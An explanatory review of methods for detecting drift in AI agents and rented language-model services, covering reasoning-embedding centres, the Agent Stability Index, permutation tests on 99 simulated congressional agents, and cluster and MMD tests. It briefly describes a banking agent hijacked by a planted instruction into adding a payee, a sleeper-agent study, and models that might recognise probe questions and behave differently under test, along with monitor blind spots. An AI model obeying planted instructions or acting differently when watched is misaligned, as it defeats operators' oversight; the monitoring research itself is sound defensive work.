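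### The centre of an agent's stated reasoning

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, July 2026) proposes applying the centre to the reasoning that a multi-step agent writes down before it acts, as well as to its final answer. The paper is written for financial institutions and gives the example of an agent that starts approving credit applications for different reasons, which somebody could exploit, while its approval rate stays at 73 per cent and so doesn't reveal the change.

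One method joins the reasoning from each run into a single text and embeds it with a pinned encoder. The average embedding of the approved runs is called the "Golden Path". The drift score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the Golden Path and the average embedding of the latest 100 runs. Because the score averages over 100 runs, a single dangerous run barely changes it.

Narayanan and Nagaraj set four conditions for the approved runs. The runs must cover the agent's documented tasks, including unusual and hostile inputs, and must not be too scattered. There must be at least 500 runs for the riskiest agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest. People must also have judged the reasoning acceptable in at least 10 per cent of the runs, so up to 450 runs in a set of 500 may go unread.

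The program calibrates the alert threshold by resampling. For the riskiest agents, it draws 500 approved runs with replacement, separately draws 100 more from the same pool, and measures the distance between the centres of the two samples. It repeats this 1,000 times and sets the threshold at the distance that only 5 per cent of the repetitions exceed.

A common shortcut sets the threshold too low because it splits the 500 runs into halves and compares those. The squared random error between the two centres is then proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. In use, the comparison is between 500 runs and 100, so the error is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, which is 50 per cent larger. In the simulation, the shortcut flagged about 90 per cent of the riskiest agents when nothing had changed.

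If the score exceeds the threshold, the program sends a sample of the reasoning to a human reviewer. It takes the agent out of service if the score exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or if the case stays open too long (two days for the riskiest agents). It also suspends the agent after a known model update until the operator builds a new Golden Path. As with any new baseline, the operator should keep the old one for comparison.

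Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the method only on 17 simulated agents, using randomly generated vectors of 128 numbers instead of embeddings of real language-model reasoning. The ten unchanged agents stayed below their thresholds, and the seven with artificial drift scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times theirs. The simulated drift was large, a turn of roughly 30 degrees if the program added the stated 0.60 at right angles to the original direction. At the false-alarm rates they chose, all ten unchanged agents would stay below their thresholds in about half of such simulations. The result shows that the arithmetic works when the data behave as assumed, but the simulation does not measure how much the wording of an agent's reasoning varies in ordinary use.

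A model's stated reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced its answer. Narayanan and Nagaraj cite experiments in which features of the input influenced a model's answer but never appeared in its explanation. They therefore treat a shift in the reasoning text as grounds for review, not as proof that the hidden computation changed. The computation may also change while the score stays steady.

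### Averages over tool calls

Averaging the steps within a run hides mistakes in the same way. Suppose a run has ten steps, nine with the embedding (1, 0) and one wrong step at (0, 1). The average is (0.9, 0.1), and its cosine with (1, 0) is 0.994, so the wrong step adds only 0.006 to the distance. The average also ignores the order of the steps, so paying a supplier and then checking the invoice gives the same result as checking first.

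*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested detectors on runs into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps, such as searching for new apps during a phone-contract task. Three standard outlier detectors using averaged step embeddings reached F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. Two of them did worse than flagging every run, which would have scored about 0.63. A small neural network that processes the embedded steps in order and compares them with the task reached 0.92, taking 32 milliseconds per run.

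That network needed 5,752 good runs for training, which a new deployment will not have. Its F1 score also fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more. Advani notes that relying on GPT-5 for the errors risks circularity. The network caught 86 and 92 per cent of the failures in two outside collections, but neither included normal runs, so its false alarm rate there is unknown.

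Even step-by-step embeddings miss some information. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector for agents hijacked by instructions planted in the data they read. It embeds each tool call together with the agent's thought, then adds four measurements of the agent's actions to supply the missing information. In one example, a banking agent looks up fees, reads a planted instruction in the result, and adds a new payee. Adding the payee changes the measurements that check for outside recipients, whereas an encoder alone would probably give similar vectors whether the payee was the customer's landlord or a thief.

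Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several such detectors, including a reconstruction of DriftNet's design. In the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of the mixed test sets. When 2 per cent of runs were attacks, a detector with a ROC AUC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alerts for every correct one. That detector used tool counts and simple behavioural measures rather than embeddings, but rare attacks reduce the precision of an embedding score in the same way.

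Detectors trained on one collection of runs also did no better than chance at ranking runs from another, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. This was a severe test because the tools, tasks and attacks all changed at once. A centre computed from an agent's own runs doesn't have to work for another company's agent, but it does have to keep working when the operator adds a new tool.

### The Agent Stability Index

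Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines embeddings with other measurements in an Agent Stability Index, published in January 2026 for systems in which several agents work together. It has twelve components in four groups:

| Group | Weight | What the three components measure |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, similarity of reasoning steps, accuracy of stated confidence |
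| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agents choose, in what order, and with what settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages per handover, whether each agent keeps to its role |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length, new kinds of error, how often people intervene |

Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three components in each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight, and adds the results. It uses windows of 50 interactions, with the first 20 interactions of each workflow as the baseline.

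Of the index's twelve components, only output similarity uses embeddings, and its weight is 0.30 / 3 = 0.10. If it fell from 1 to 0 while the other eleven stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.90, above Rath's 0.85 threshold for detectable drift. An operator should therefore also plot the embedding score separately.

Rath simulated 847 workflows: 412 in business automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and the middle half of cases reached that point between interactions 52 and 114. These figures come from a simulation, not from deployed agents. Any alert would come later, because Rath's formal rule requires the index to stay below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

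The window length also affects the median. The index measures windows of 50 interactions, so a quarter of the cases that crossed the threshold did so almost as soon as the first window was full.

In the simulation, the decline also speeds up, from 0.08 points per 50 interactions at the start to 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. Rath takes this as a sign that drift causes more drift, but the rate depends on the assumptions programmed into the simulation. Workflows with an index below 0.70 succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for those above 0.85, and needed about three times as many human interventions. Human intervention is one of the index's twelve components, so part of that difference follows from how the index is defined.

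The methods section makes clear that the workflows were simulated, but the limitations section could mislead a quick reader because it mentions "observation windows" of up to 18 months and systems "built on" GPT-4 and Claude 3. Rath offers the simulation's parameters on request and promises to release the code on publication. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent metrics, already lists the index as a way to quantify drift. The index may well be useful as a checklist of what to log, but its weights and thresholds still need to be tested on real agents.

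### Measurements on real models

In experiments with real language models, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that divergence from a reference model levelled off, unlike Rath's accelerating decline. They had three models play customers in retail and airline conversations and measured, at each turn, how far the model's word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, the reference. The conversations were short, and some runs included reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, so the result doesn't rule out a decline over hundreds of turns.

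The reminders raised the grades given by another language model by 16 to 27 per cent, but the embedding-based semantic similarity scores changed by no more than 3 per cent and fell for two of the three models. If the grades were right, an operator watching only similarity would have missed a clear improvement.

Some apparent drift comes from the test itself. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, compared the distributions of one agent's responses in very long sessions and at first found a change, but it was caused by repeating the same passage to fill the session. With varied text, Tanner found no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens.

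The closest evidence from a deployed agent comes from human ratings, not embeddings. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 job interviews that a voice-and-video agent conducted between March and August 2026. Adjusted for each reviewer's strictness, the agent's reliability rose by about half a standard deviation. Engineers were improving the agent throughout, so this does not show how an unmodified agent would behave over time.

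Most of the change came in a few steps. One followed a software release in April, and another came around the releases in late July. The company's change log doesn't explain a third, in late May, which could have come from an unlogged change, a silent model update or a different mix of candidates. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, uncertainty about the agent's reliability would be as large as the biggest change they measured around a release. Because they had only 14 batches of interviews, that estimate is imprecise, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks.

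## Repeated questions to 99 simulated members of Congress

A score computed from live traffic depends on both what users ask and how the agent answers. An operator can keep the questions constant by sending the agent the same probe questions, worded the same way, each time. The sleeper-agent study compared each probe answer with four stored ones. In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2026) instead compare an agent's whole set of answers between dates, and they tested this on 99 agents that each imitate a member of the US Congress. They posted the paper in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026.

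The Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space (TDKPS) method gives each agent one position on a map for each date. A statistical test then checks whether an agent moved further between two dates than the ordinary variation in its answers would explain.

### Ninety-nine politicians and fourteen dates

The agents come from an earlier project, *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, in which Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave language models access to the tweets of individual members and reported that the models wrote tweets "largely indistinguishable" from real ones. The drift test needs only agents whose data change at known times, so it would work almost as well if the imitations were poor.

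Bridgeford and Helm kept the members who held office continuously from 2016 to 2025 and had posted more than 100 tweets by the end of March 2018. All 99 agents run on the same model, Mistral's Ministral 8B, and differ only in the politician's name and the tweets they can draw on. For each question, a program finds the member's two most relevant tweets posted by a cut-off date and places them before the question. The 14 cut-off dates are the ends of March and September in each year from 2018 to 2024.

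One question was how perceptions of risk influenced compliance with quarantine. For the agent simulating Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, with a cut-off of 1 April 2020, the program retrieved a tweet about a parade that had spread infection in his home town a century earlier. The agent answered that seeing COVID-19 deaths in a community made people follow health guidance more closely.

ChatGPT wrote 100 questions each on public health, general politics, and sweets. Each of the 99 agents answered every question 25 times at each of the 14 dates, which gives 3,465,000 answers per subject. The encoder nomic-embed-text-v1.5 turned each answer into 768 numbers.

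Only the tweets changed from date to date. The model came out in October 2024, so the earlier dates are cut-offs in an archive, not days when the agents were run. The experiment therefore tests whether the method detects new data, but not whether it detects silent model updates, although the calculation would be the same for both.

The questions were also chosen with hindsight. Bridgeford and Helm asked ChatGPT for topics that had been relevant between 2016 and 2025, a period that includes the pandemic. An operator choosing a fixed set of 100 health questions in early 2018 probably would not have thought to ask about quarantine.

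### From answers to a map

The program first averages the 25 embeddings for each question. This gives 100 averages of 768 numbers each, or 76,800 numbers, for each agent at each date.

The next step measures the distance between every pair of these sets, whether from two agents or from one agent at two dates. The program subtracts one set from the other number by number, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose there are only two questions and the encoder gives two numbers per answer. From March to September, an agent's average answer to the first question stays at (0.8, 0.6), while its average answer to the second moves from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.5, 0.5). The differences are 0, 0, 0.3 and −0.4, so the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

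With 99 agents and 14 dates, there are 1,386 positions and almost 960,000 distances between them. Multidimensional scaling turns these distances into a map, placing the points so that the straight-line distances between them match the measured ones as closely as possible. Three points at distances of 3, 4 and 5 fit exactly on a flat map. Four points that are all 1 apart form a pyramid, so a flat map has to distort some of their distances. The program used three dimensions for the members of Congress, so the map doesn't show any change that needs a fourth.

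The methods described so far score each output against a stored sentence or centre. Here the questions and the encoder are fixed, but an agent's position is meaningful only relative to the other agents and dates. Adding a fifteenth date means recomputing the map, which can shift all the old positions. Coordinates from two maps are therefore not comparable, and an operator has to keep the embeddings themselves.

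Putting all the dates on one map makes movement visible. Scaling determines only the distances between points, so a map can come out rotated or mirrored. If each date had its own map, a rotation between maps would look as if every agent had moved.

*Tracking the perspectives of interacting language models* (Helm, Duderstadt and colleagues, 2024) introduced the older, single-date version as the Data Kernel Perspective Space. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment with 550 versions of a Llama 2 model, created by placing a short statement about the statistician Ronald Fisher before every question. Half of the statements concerned his work in statistics and half his support for eugenics. A map based on one answer to each of 100 questions about Fisher separated the two groups.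 A small addition to an agent's instructions can therefore visibly move it on such a map, at least if the questions concern the same subject as the addition.

*Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) gives conditions under which a map drawn from sampled answers approaches the one that unlimited answers would produce, and *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) bounds the error. Both results concern average answers. If an agent shifts from moderate answers to extreme ones in both directions, its average, and therefore its position on the map, can stay the same.

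### Shuffling the answers

Two batches of 25 answers never have exactly the same average, so every agent moves a little on the map even if nothing has changed. A permutation test works out how much movement to expect. It starts from the assumption that the agent is the same at both dates. If so, the date attached to each answer is an arbitrary label, and exchanging labels should make no difference. The test has four steps:

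1. Measure the distance between the agent's positions in, say, March and September.
2. For each question, mix the 25 March answers with the 25 September answers and deal them at random into two piles of 25.
3. Average each pile, place both sets of averages on the original map, and measure the distance between them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count the shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

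The p-value follows from the count:

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 12 of 999 shuffles are at least as extreme as the real arrangement, p = (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. An unchanged agent would produce a movement at least this large about 13 times in 1,000. The 1 added to each count is the real arrangement, which is also one of the possible arrangements of the answers. Because it is always counted, the lowest possible p-value with 999 shuffles is 0.001.

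The number of answers limits how low the p-value can be, as a smaller example shows. Suppose there is one question and each answer is a single number: 1, 2 and 3 in March, and 7, 8 and 9 in September. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six numbers to each date, and two of them separate the low numbers from the high ones. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, even though the answers from the two dates don't overlap. With four answers per date, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

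The test assumes that the answers are independent, but not that the embeddings are normally distributed. Bridgeford and Helm asked each question in isolation, which suits the independence assumption, and they note that the test would need to be extended for agents with a conversation history. The shuffles reproduce only the variation within each date, so if a service answers slightly differently on a busy afternoon and the operator collects all 25 answers then, the test may report a changed agent when only the load on the service differed. Spreading the 25 answers over a week makes this less likely.

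Testing 99 agents over 13 intervals between dates gives 1,287 tests per subject, and about 64 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if no agent had changed. Bridgeford and Helm therefore examined all the p-values for an interval together. If no agent has changed, the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas real change produces an excess of small ones.

### Testing a whole group

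Running the shuffles for every agent takes a lot of computation, because each shuffle needs new averages and new distances. For a group, such as all the Republicans, Bridgeford and Helm use a faster test that works on the finished map. Its measure is the energy distance:

energy distance = 2 × mean distance between dates − mean distance at date 1 − mean distance at date 2

All three means exclude the distance between an agent and itself. Suppose the members of a group are 0.5 apart on average in both March and September, but one member's March position and another's September position are 0.8 apart on average. The energy distance is 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6. If nobody moves, all three means are 0.5 and the energy distance is 0. It also increases when a group spreads out around the same centre, as a party might when it becomes more divided.

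To get a p-value, the program goes through the agents separately, swapping each one's two dates with a 50% chance, and then recalculates the energy distance. It repeats this many times and applies the same formula as before. This compares each agent with itself, so lasting differences between agents don't obscure a change over time.

The test needs at least six agents to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. Five agents allow only 32 patterns of swaps, and swapping all five gives the same energy distance as swapping none. At least 2 of the 32 patterns therefore match the real result, so the true p-value can't fall below 0.0625. The test can also miss agents that trade places, because the group as a whole then looks the same as before.

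### Detection and false alarms in simulations

In the real data nobody knows which agents changed, so Bridgeford and Helm measured the error rates on artificial vectors. Half of the simulated agents changed between two dates. They compared TDKPS with an "oracle", which uses information about how the change is hidden in the simulated data, and with distance correlation, a general test that they applied to each question separately before combining the p-values.

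TDKPS performed almost as well as the oracle. When the change was small and each question had 25 answers, it detected more than 90 per cent of the changed agents once there were 25 questions. Detection also improved with more agents on the map. With ten questions, it rose from 55 per cent with two agents to 90 per cent with 100. A shop with a single assistant could perhaps add a few frozen models to its map and have them answer the same questions, though nobody has tested that here. Distance correlation detected fewer than 15 per cent of changes of the same size, and its false alarms increased with the number of questions.

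The group test also did well, detecting about half of the changes with 10 agents and more than 95 per cent with 80. Its false alarm rate was near the intended 5 per cent. However, the artificial data suit these methods because each simulated agent has a stable character and normally distributed noise. Real answers may be less orderly, and Bridgeford and Helm list the narrow range of simulations as one thing to improve.

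The test for single agents has a flaw. At a threshold of 5 per cent, it raised false alarms for 5 to 10 per cent of unchanged agents. Bridgeford and Helm trace this to the use of the same answers for drawing the map and for testing movement on it. Their remedy is to split the answers at random, draw the map with one half, and run the test on the other:

| Answers per question | False alarms, standard | False alarms, split | Changes detected, standard | Changes detected, split |
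|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2% | 3.9% | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| 20 | 7.3% | 4.7% | 90.5% | 78.0% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 5.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

Splitting brings the false-alarm rate back to about 5 per cent. It also leaves fewer answers for the test, which matters a lot with 10 answers per question but little with 50. Without splitting, increasing the number of answers from 20 to 50 lowered the standard test's false-alarm rate only from 7.3 to 7.1 per cent. Bridgeford and Helm still used the standard test on the simulated members of Congress, because they judged a fourfold increase in computation to be too much.

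In another simulation, the standard test was much worse at detecting changes that affected fewer questions. With the size of the change per question held constant, it detected 92.8 per cent of changes when all 20 questions were affected, 58.4 per cent when half were, and 8.3 per cent when only one was, which is hardly more than its false-alarm rate. When the change in that one question was 4.47 times as large, the test detected it 92.4 per cent of the time.

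The distance formula explains the figure. One question that moves by 4.47 contributes 4.47² ≈ 20 to the sum of squares, the same as 20 questions that each move by 1. Extra questions therefore help only if the change affects them, and otherwise they add noise. (The appendix describes each question as having an independent 5 per cent chance of being affected. That would leave about 36 per cent of the trials without any affected question, which is impossible to reconcile with 92.4 per cent detection. The program must have ensured that there was at least one.)

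### What moved during the pandemic

Bridgeford and Helm used the pandemic as a natural experiment, since it was an outside event that they didn't control but whose date they knew. They ranked the 13 intervals by how far the agents moved on average, and tested whether the largest movements were closest to April 2021, the middle of the first two years of COVID-19. They measured this with Kendall's tau (K), which compares every pair of intervals. K is 1 if the interval nearer to April 2021 always has the larger movement, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if the nearer interval always has the smaller movement.

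| Questions | K | p |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets | 0.01 | 0.956 |

A K of 0.51 means that about three quarters of the comparisons came out in the expected order. For sweets, about half did, which is no better than chance.

The pattern for public health is convincing, but the evidence that subjects differ is weaker than it looks. With only 13 intervals, K varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.21, so the gap of 0.17 between health and politics could easily be random. A significant result for one subject and a non-significant result for another don't show that the two differ significantly, and the paper reports no test of that difference.

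The p-values for single agents provide better evidence. For the health questions, the four intervals with the greatest excess of small p-values were the four that ended in the first two years of the pandemic. If all orders were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 715. However, large movements may occur in consecutive intervals for other reasons. Four consecutive intervals can fall in only ten places, so 1 in 10 is a more cautious figure.

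The group test agreed with the tests of single agents. K between the group test's p-values and the combined p-values for individual members was 0.69 for Republicans, 0.43 for Democrats and 0.62 for all members. During the pandemic, the group test also showed larger movements for health than for the other two subjects.

Bridgeford and Helm argue that these results support a causal reading, because politicians' opinions did not cause the virus. Since the model and instructions were fixed, the answers could change only because the program retrieved different tweets. But a new tweet can displace an older one by matching the question more closely, even if the politician's opinion has not changed. The study shows that the method detected a large change in the agents' source material at about the right time, which makes it a fair test of a drift detector but less informative about opinions in Congress.

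An appendix repeats the group test with three other encoders, including the small Sentence-BERT model from the sleeper-agent study. All four encoders put the 13 intervals in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.99. Changing the number of retrieved tweets to one or three had more effect, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.87. That makes sense because the tweets help produce the answers that the encoder measures. The encoder check covered only the health questions and the group test, so it doesn't show that every encoder would detect a subtle change in one agent.

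### What control questions can rule out

The agents' answers shifted on public health, general politics and even sweets. If Bridgeford and Helm had asked only about health, they would have found changes in nearly any year and could have attributed them to whatever was in the news. The other two subjects serve as controls because the suspected cause should affect them less or not at all. A shift on sweets indicates general drift, for example in how politicians write. A shift on general politics also includes the ordinary evolution of party positions. Only the shift on public health beyond these effects needs a specific explanation.

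A shop can do the same after replacing its refund policy, by asking the assistant about refunds, deliveries, and something unrelated, such as how to measure a shelf. If only the refund answers move, the new document is the likely cause. If all three move by similar amounts, the cause is probably something they share, such as the model or the standing instructions. A new encoder would also move every answer, so control questions alone can't show whether the agent or the encoder changed.

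Controls are rarely completely unaffected. In another experiment, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues used 50 models that had received extra training on questions and answers from the internet, half of which had seen some on politics. They tried to identify that half from the models' answers. With enough questions on unrelated topics they did better than chance, and 50 such questions were about as useful as 10 on politics, because training on one subject slightly alters a model's language everywhere. The shop should therefore compare how far the answers to each group of questions move.

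Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, found the same pattern with 100 models and worked out what it means for the choice of questions. In their simplest case, a share ρ of all possible questions carries no information about the difference between two kinds of model. The chance that m random questions are all uninformative is then ρ^m. If ρ is 0.8, this chance is about 11 per cent for ten questions and about 1 per cent for twenty. One informative question among twenty may still be too few to detect a small change, as the simulations above showed. Their paper also describes a way to pick out informative questions from the answers of models whose differences are known, but an operator watching for an unknown kind of drift has no such examples.

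In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) separate questions with a fixed correct answer from those whose correct answer changes, such as today's weather. They note that a test between two dates flags any natural drift as a change. An agent that began to mention COVID-19 in 2020, for example, was working properly. It helps the shop to record beside each probe question whether the right answer depends on the date or on a document that somebody may edit.

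### Probe questions or live traffic

Probe questions stay the same all year, so a Christmas rush of delivery questions can't lower the score. They also take little compute. Bridgeford and Helm needed about three hours on one graphics processor for all 99 agents to answer 100 questions 25 times, or under two minutes per agent.

Probes cover only the topics somebody thought to ask about. If the assistant starts giving bad advice about gift cards and no probe mentions them, the map won't show the change. Isolated questions also miss faults that appear only late in a long session, or when a customer is angry or pastes in a long email.

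Answers to a repeated question may not be independent. An agent with a memory may store its first answer and reuse it, and some services cache answers and return them when the same question arrives again. The 25 answers would then be copies of one answer, and a chance difference between March and September would look highly significant. Asking each time in a new session, with memory and caching turned off, avoids this but leaves the memory untested.

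Twenty-five identical questions in a row also don't resemble ordinary customer traffic. A model that has learned to recognise tests, or a provider that wants to do well on them, could treat the probes differently from real requests. Probes drawn from real customer questions in the baseline period, with personal details removed, are harder to spot and closer to what users ask. Mixing them into normal traffic a few at a time also makes them harder to spot.

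Live traffic has none of these blind spots. An operator can partly correct for changes in its inputs by scoring each topic separately and giving the topics the same weights every month. If refunds score 0.8 and deliveries 0.6, fixed weights of 90 and 10 per cent give 0.78 every month, including December. This corrects only for topics the operator has separated. The refund score may still change if people asking about refunds in December are in a hurry and write only three words.

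It is worth both testing the agent with fixed probe questions and scoring its live answers. If the probe answers change, changed questions can't be the reason. If only the live scores change, either users are asking different things or the agent has changed in ways the probes don't cover. The quickest way to find out is to put some of the new live questions to the old version of the agent, if the operator still has one.

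## Language-model services that change without notice

A company that rents a model over the internet may want to know whether it is still getting the model it tested. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several incidents from 2025 that show why the model may have changed. Three times, rogue employees or a bad update altered the standing instructions for the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X. Infrastructure bugs also degraded the answers from Anthropic's Claude and went undetected for weeks, affecting 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

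The Claude case would be hard for a customer to detect from a mean score, because five in six requests still went through normally. Tests that compare whole batches of outputs can detect some changes that leave the mean unchanged.

### Comparing cluster shares

Suppose the shop's assistant answers refund questions in one of three ways: it sets out the full steps, with embedding (0.8, 0.6); gives a short summary, with embedding (1, 0); or apologises and sends a link, with embedding (0.8, −0.6). If the reference point is (1, 0), full steps and apologies both score 0.8, and summaries score 1. The assistant can therefore replace full steps with apologies without changing its mean score.

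Clustering reveals the change. The operator embeds the baseline outputs and runs a program such as k-means, which places a chosen number of centres so that the outputs lie close to them. The operator records the share of outputs nearest to each centre, keeps the centres fixed, and calculates the shares again for each new batch. The population stability index then combines the changes into one number:

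PSI = sum over clusters of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

| Kind of answer | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full steps | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Summary | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Apology and link | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

The mean score is 0.86 in both periods. A popular rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as no real change, regardless of batch size. Chance alone would produce a shift this large about one time in five with 100 outputs in each batch, but less than one time in a million with 1,000 in each.

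If a cluster empties completely, the index becomes infinite because the formula takes the logarithm of zero. A new kind of answer causes a different problem, because the program has to assign it to the nearest old centre, however distant. The program could detect such answers by also tracking the distance to that centre.

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) uses this procedure with another index, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how far the old and new shares each lie from the average of the two, and it stays finite when a cluster is empty. In the shop's example it is 0.008, about an eighth of the population stability index, so the two indexes need different thresholds.

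Four of the five authors worked at Fiddler AI, which sells such monitoring, and the paper includes lessons from 18 months of use. One customer, an online design platform, monitored what people typed into its search bar. For two and a half months, the program compared each day's queries with a baseline of 500,000 queries. In the fifth week the drift value rose and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. That week, the company had changed how its software processed those queries.

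The alert was useful because somebody could find the cluster responsible and read the texts in it. This applies to an agent's outputs as well as to the inputs in this example. Fiddler's users asked for a way to inspect clusters, and the company added sample texts and a list of distinctive words for each one.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy compares two batches without dividing them into clusters. It requires a kernel, a function k that takes two outputs and returns their similarity. If x and x′ are different outputs from the old batch, and y and y′ are different outputs from the new one, then

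MMD² = mean of k(x, x′) + mean of k(y, y′) − 2 × mean of k(x, y)

The first two terms measure the similarity of outputs within each batch, and the last measures similarity across batches. If nothing has changed, an old output resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the terms cancel except for random error. The energy distance from the congressional study has the same structure but uses distances instead of similarities, so its signs are reversed.

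The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. With the dot product as the kernel, MMD² is the squared distance between the two batches' centres, so it can't detect a change that leaves the centre in place. A common alternative is a kernel such as k = exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two outputs. It gives identical outputs a similarity of 1 and more distant outputs a lower similarity.

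Suppose every old answer lies at 0 on a line, while half of the new ones lie at −1 and half at +1. Both batches have a mean of 0, so the dot product gives an MMD² of 0. With the other kernel, the similarity within the old batch is 1. Within the new batch, half the pairs are identical and half are 2 apart, so the mean similarity is (1 + 0.018) / 2 = 0.509. Every pair across the batches is 1 apart, with a similarity of 0.368. MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.509 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.773.

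An operator can set the threshold with a permutation test or by comparing pairs of normal batches. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) make 1,000 such comparisons and set the threshold at the level that 5 per cent of them exceed. Their program embeds incoming queries rather than outputs, because it is meant to catch people who copy a model by sending it thousands of questions.

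In use, the detector raised false alarms on only 0.3 per cent of normal batches. This is probably because it averages each new batch's score over 20 reference batches, which reduces random scatter, whereas the threshold is based on comparisons of single pairs. The threshold is therefore higher than a 5 per cent false-alarm rate requires, so the detector misses some changes it could catch.

The program detected attacks much more often in larger batches. When 5 per cent of the queries in a batch came from an attacker, it detected 1.2 per cent of batches of 100 queries and 74.4 per cent of batches of 1,500. When attackers had also supplied 5 per cent of the queries used as the baseline, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.1 to 62.7 per cent. A company that records its baseline during an unnoticed fault could likewise get false alarms once the provider fixes the fault.

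### How much the encoder matters

Gupta and colleagues compared six ways of turning text into numbers. They changed the proportions of different categories in newsgroup posts and online comments and measured how much the drift value rose. They also compared Amazon food reviews from different years. OpenAI's Ada-001 and Ada-002 encoders and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder responded well, though none was always the best. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, responded poorly. BERT, an early language model, and TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are, did well in some cases and badly in others.

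Using more than about 10 clusters or 256 numbers per text hardly improved the drift value. All of these encoders are now old. A large drift value also doesn't necessarily mean good detection, because a sensitive encoder may respond more to random variation too, and the comparison includes no false-alarm rates.

Liu and colleagues report false-alarm and detection rates for five newer encoders. False-alarm rates stayed between 0.3 and 1.7 per cent. In the hardest case, where 5 per cent of queries came from an attacker, detection rates ranged from 52.0 per cent with the small Sentence-BERT model to 72.1 per cent with e5-base-v2. When the attacker's share was 10 per cent, detection rates exceeded 90 per cent with all five encoders, and the small Sentence-BERT model had a higher rate than two of the others.

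The choice of encoder therefore seems to matter most when changes are small. That would explain why four encoders gave such similar results for the simulated politicians, whose source material changed a lot during the pandemic. An operator could mix a few known bad answers into a normal batch and see which encoder detects them, which is more informative than a general ranking of encoders.

### Comparing the words themselves

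A customer can check whether a provider has altered a model by comparing the text directly, without an encoder. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) calculated the maximum mean discrepancy with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. "Your refund takes five days" and "Your refund takes ten days" match in four of five positions. Adding "Sure," to the start of the first sentence moves every word along by one, so it no longer matches the original in any position, although an encoder would place the two versions close together.

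This kernel measures wording rather than meaning, and it can miss changes even in wording because it depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose a model answers two questions with "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, then switches to an even split between "yes no" and "no yes". Both words are still equally common at each position, so the discrepancy stays at zero.

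The other kernels in the main comparison also work on strings. One checks whether two answers are identical, and another counts all the sequences of tokens they share. Gao and colleagues did not include an embedding kernel there, so the study doesn't show whether embeddings would have done better or worse.

The researchers first altered models themselves. Some alterations quantised the model, storing its weights less precisely to save money, and others added a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes the output identifiable later. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent. But the rate varied widely. For one Llama model, it was 100 per cent for 4-bit quantisation and 8 per cent for the milder 8-bit kind, barely above the false-alarm rate.

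The test also detected extra training on computer code, even though the prompts asked the model to continue passages from Wikipedia. Helm and colleagues likewise found that training on one subject slightly changes a model's answers on others. A customer may therefore be able to detect a change without knowing which subject to ask about.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model as served by a particular company. The models were four versions of Meta's Llama, and because Meta publishes their weights, the researchers could run the originals for comparison. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the ordinary half-precision version. They flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's. Perplexity's answers to one prompt were noticeably less varied than the original model's.

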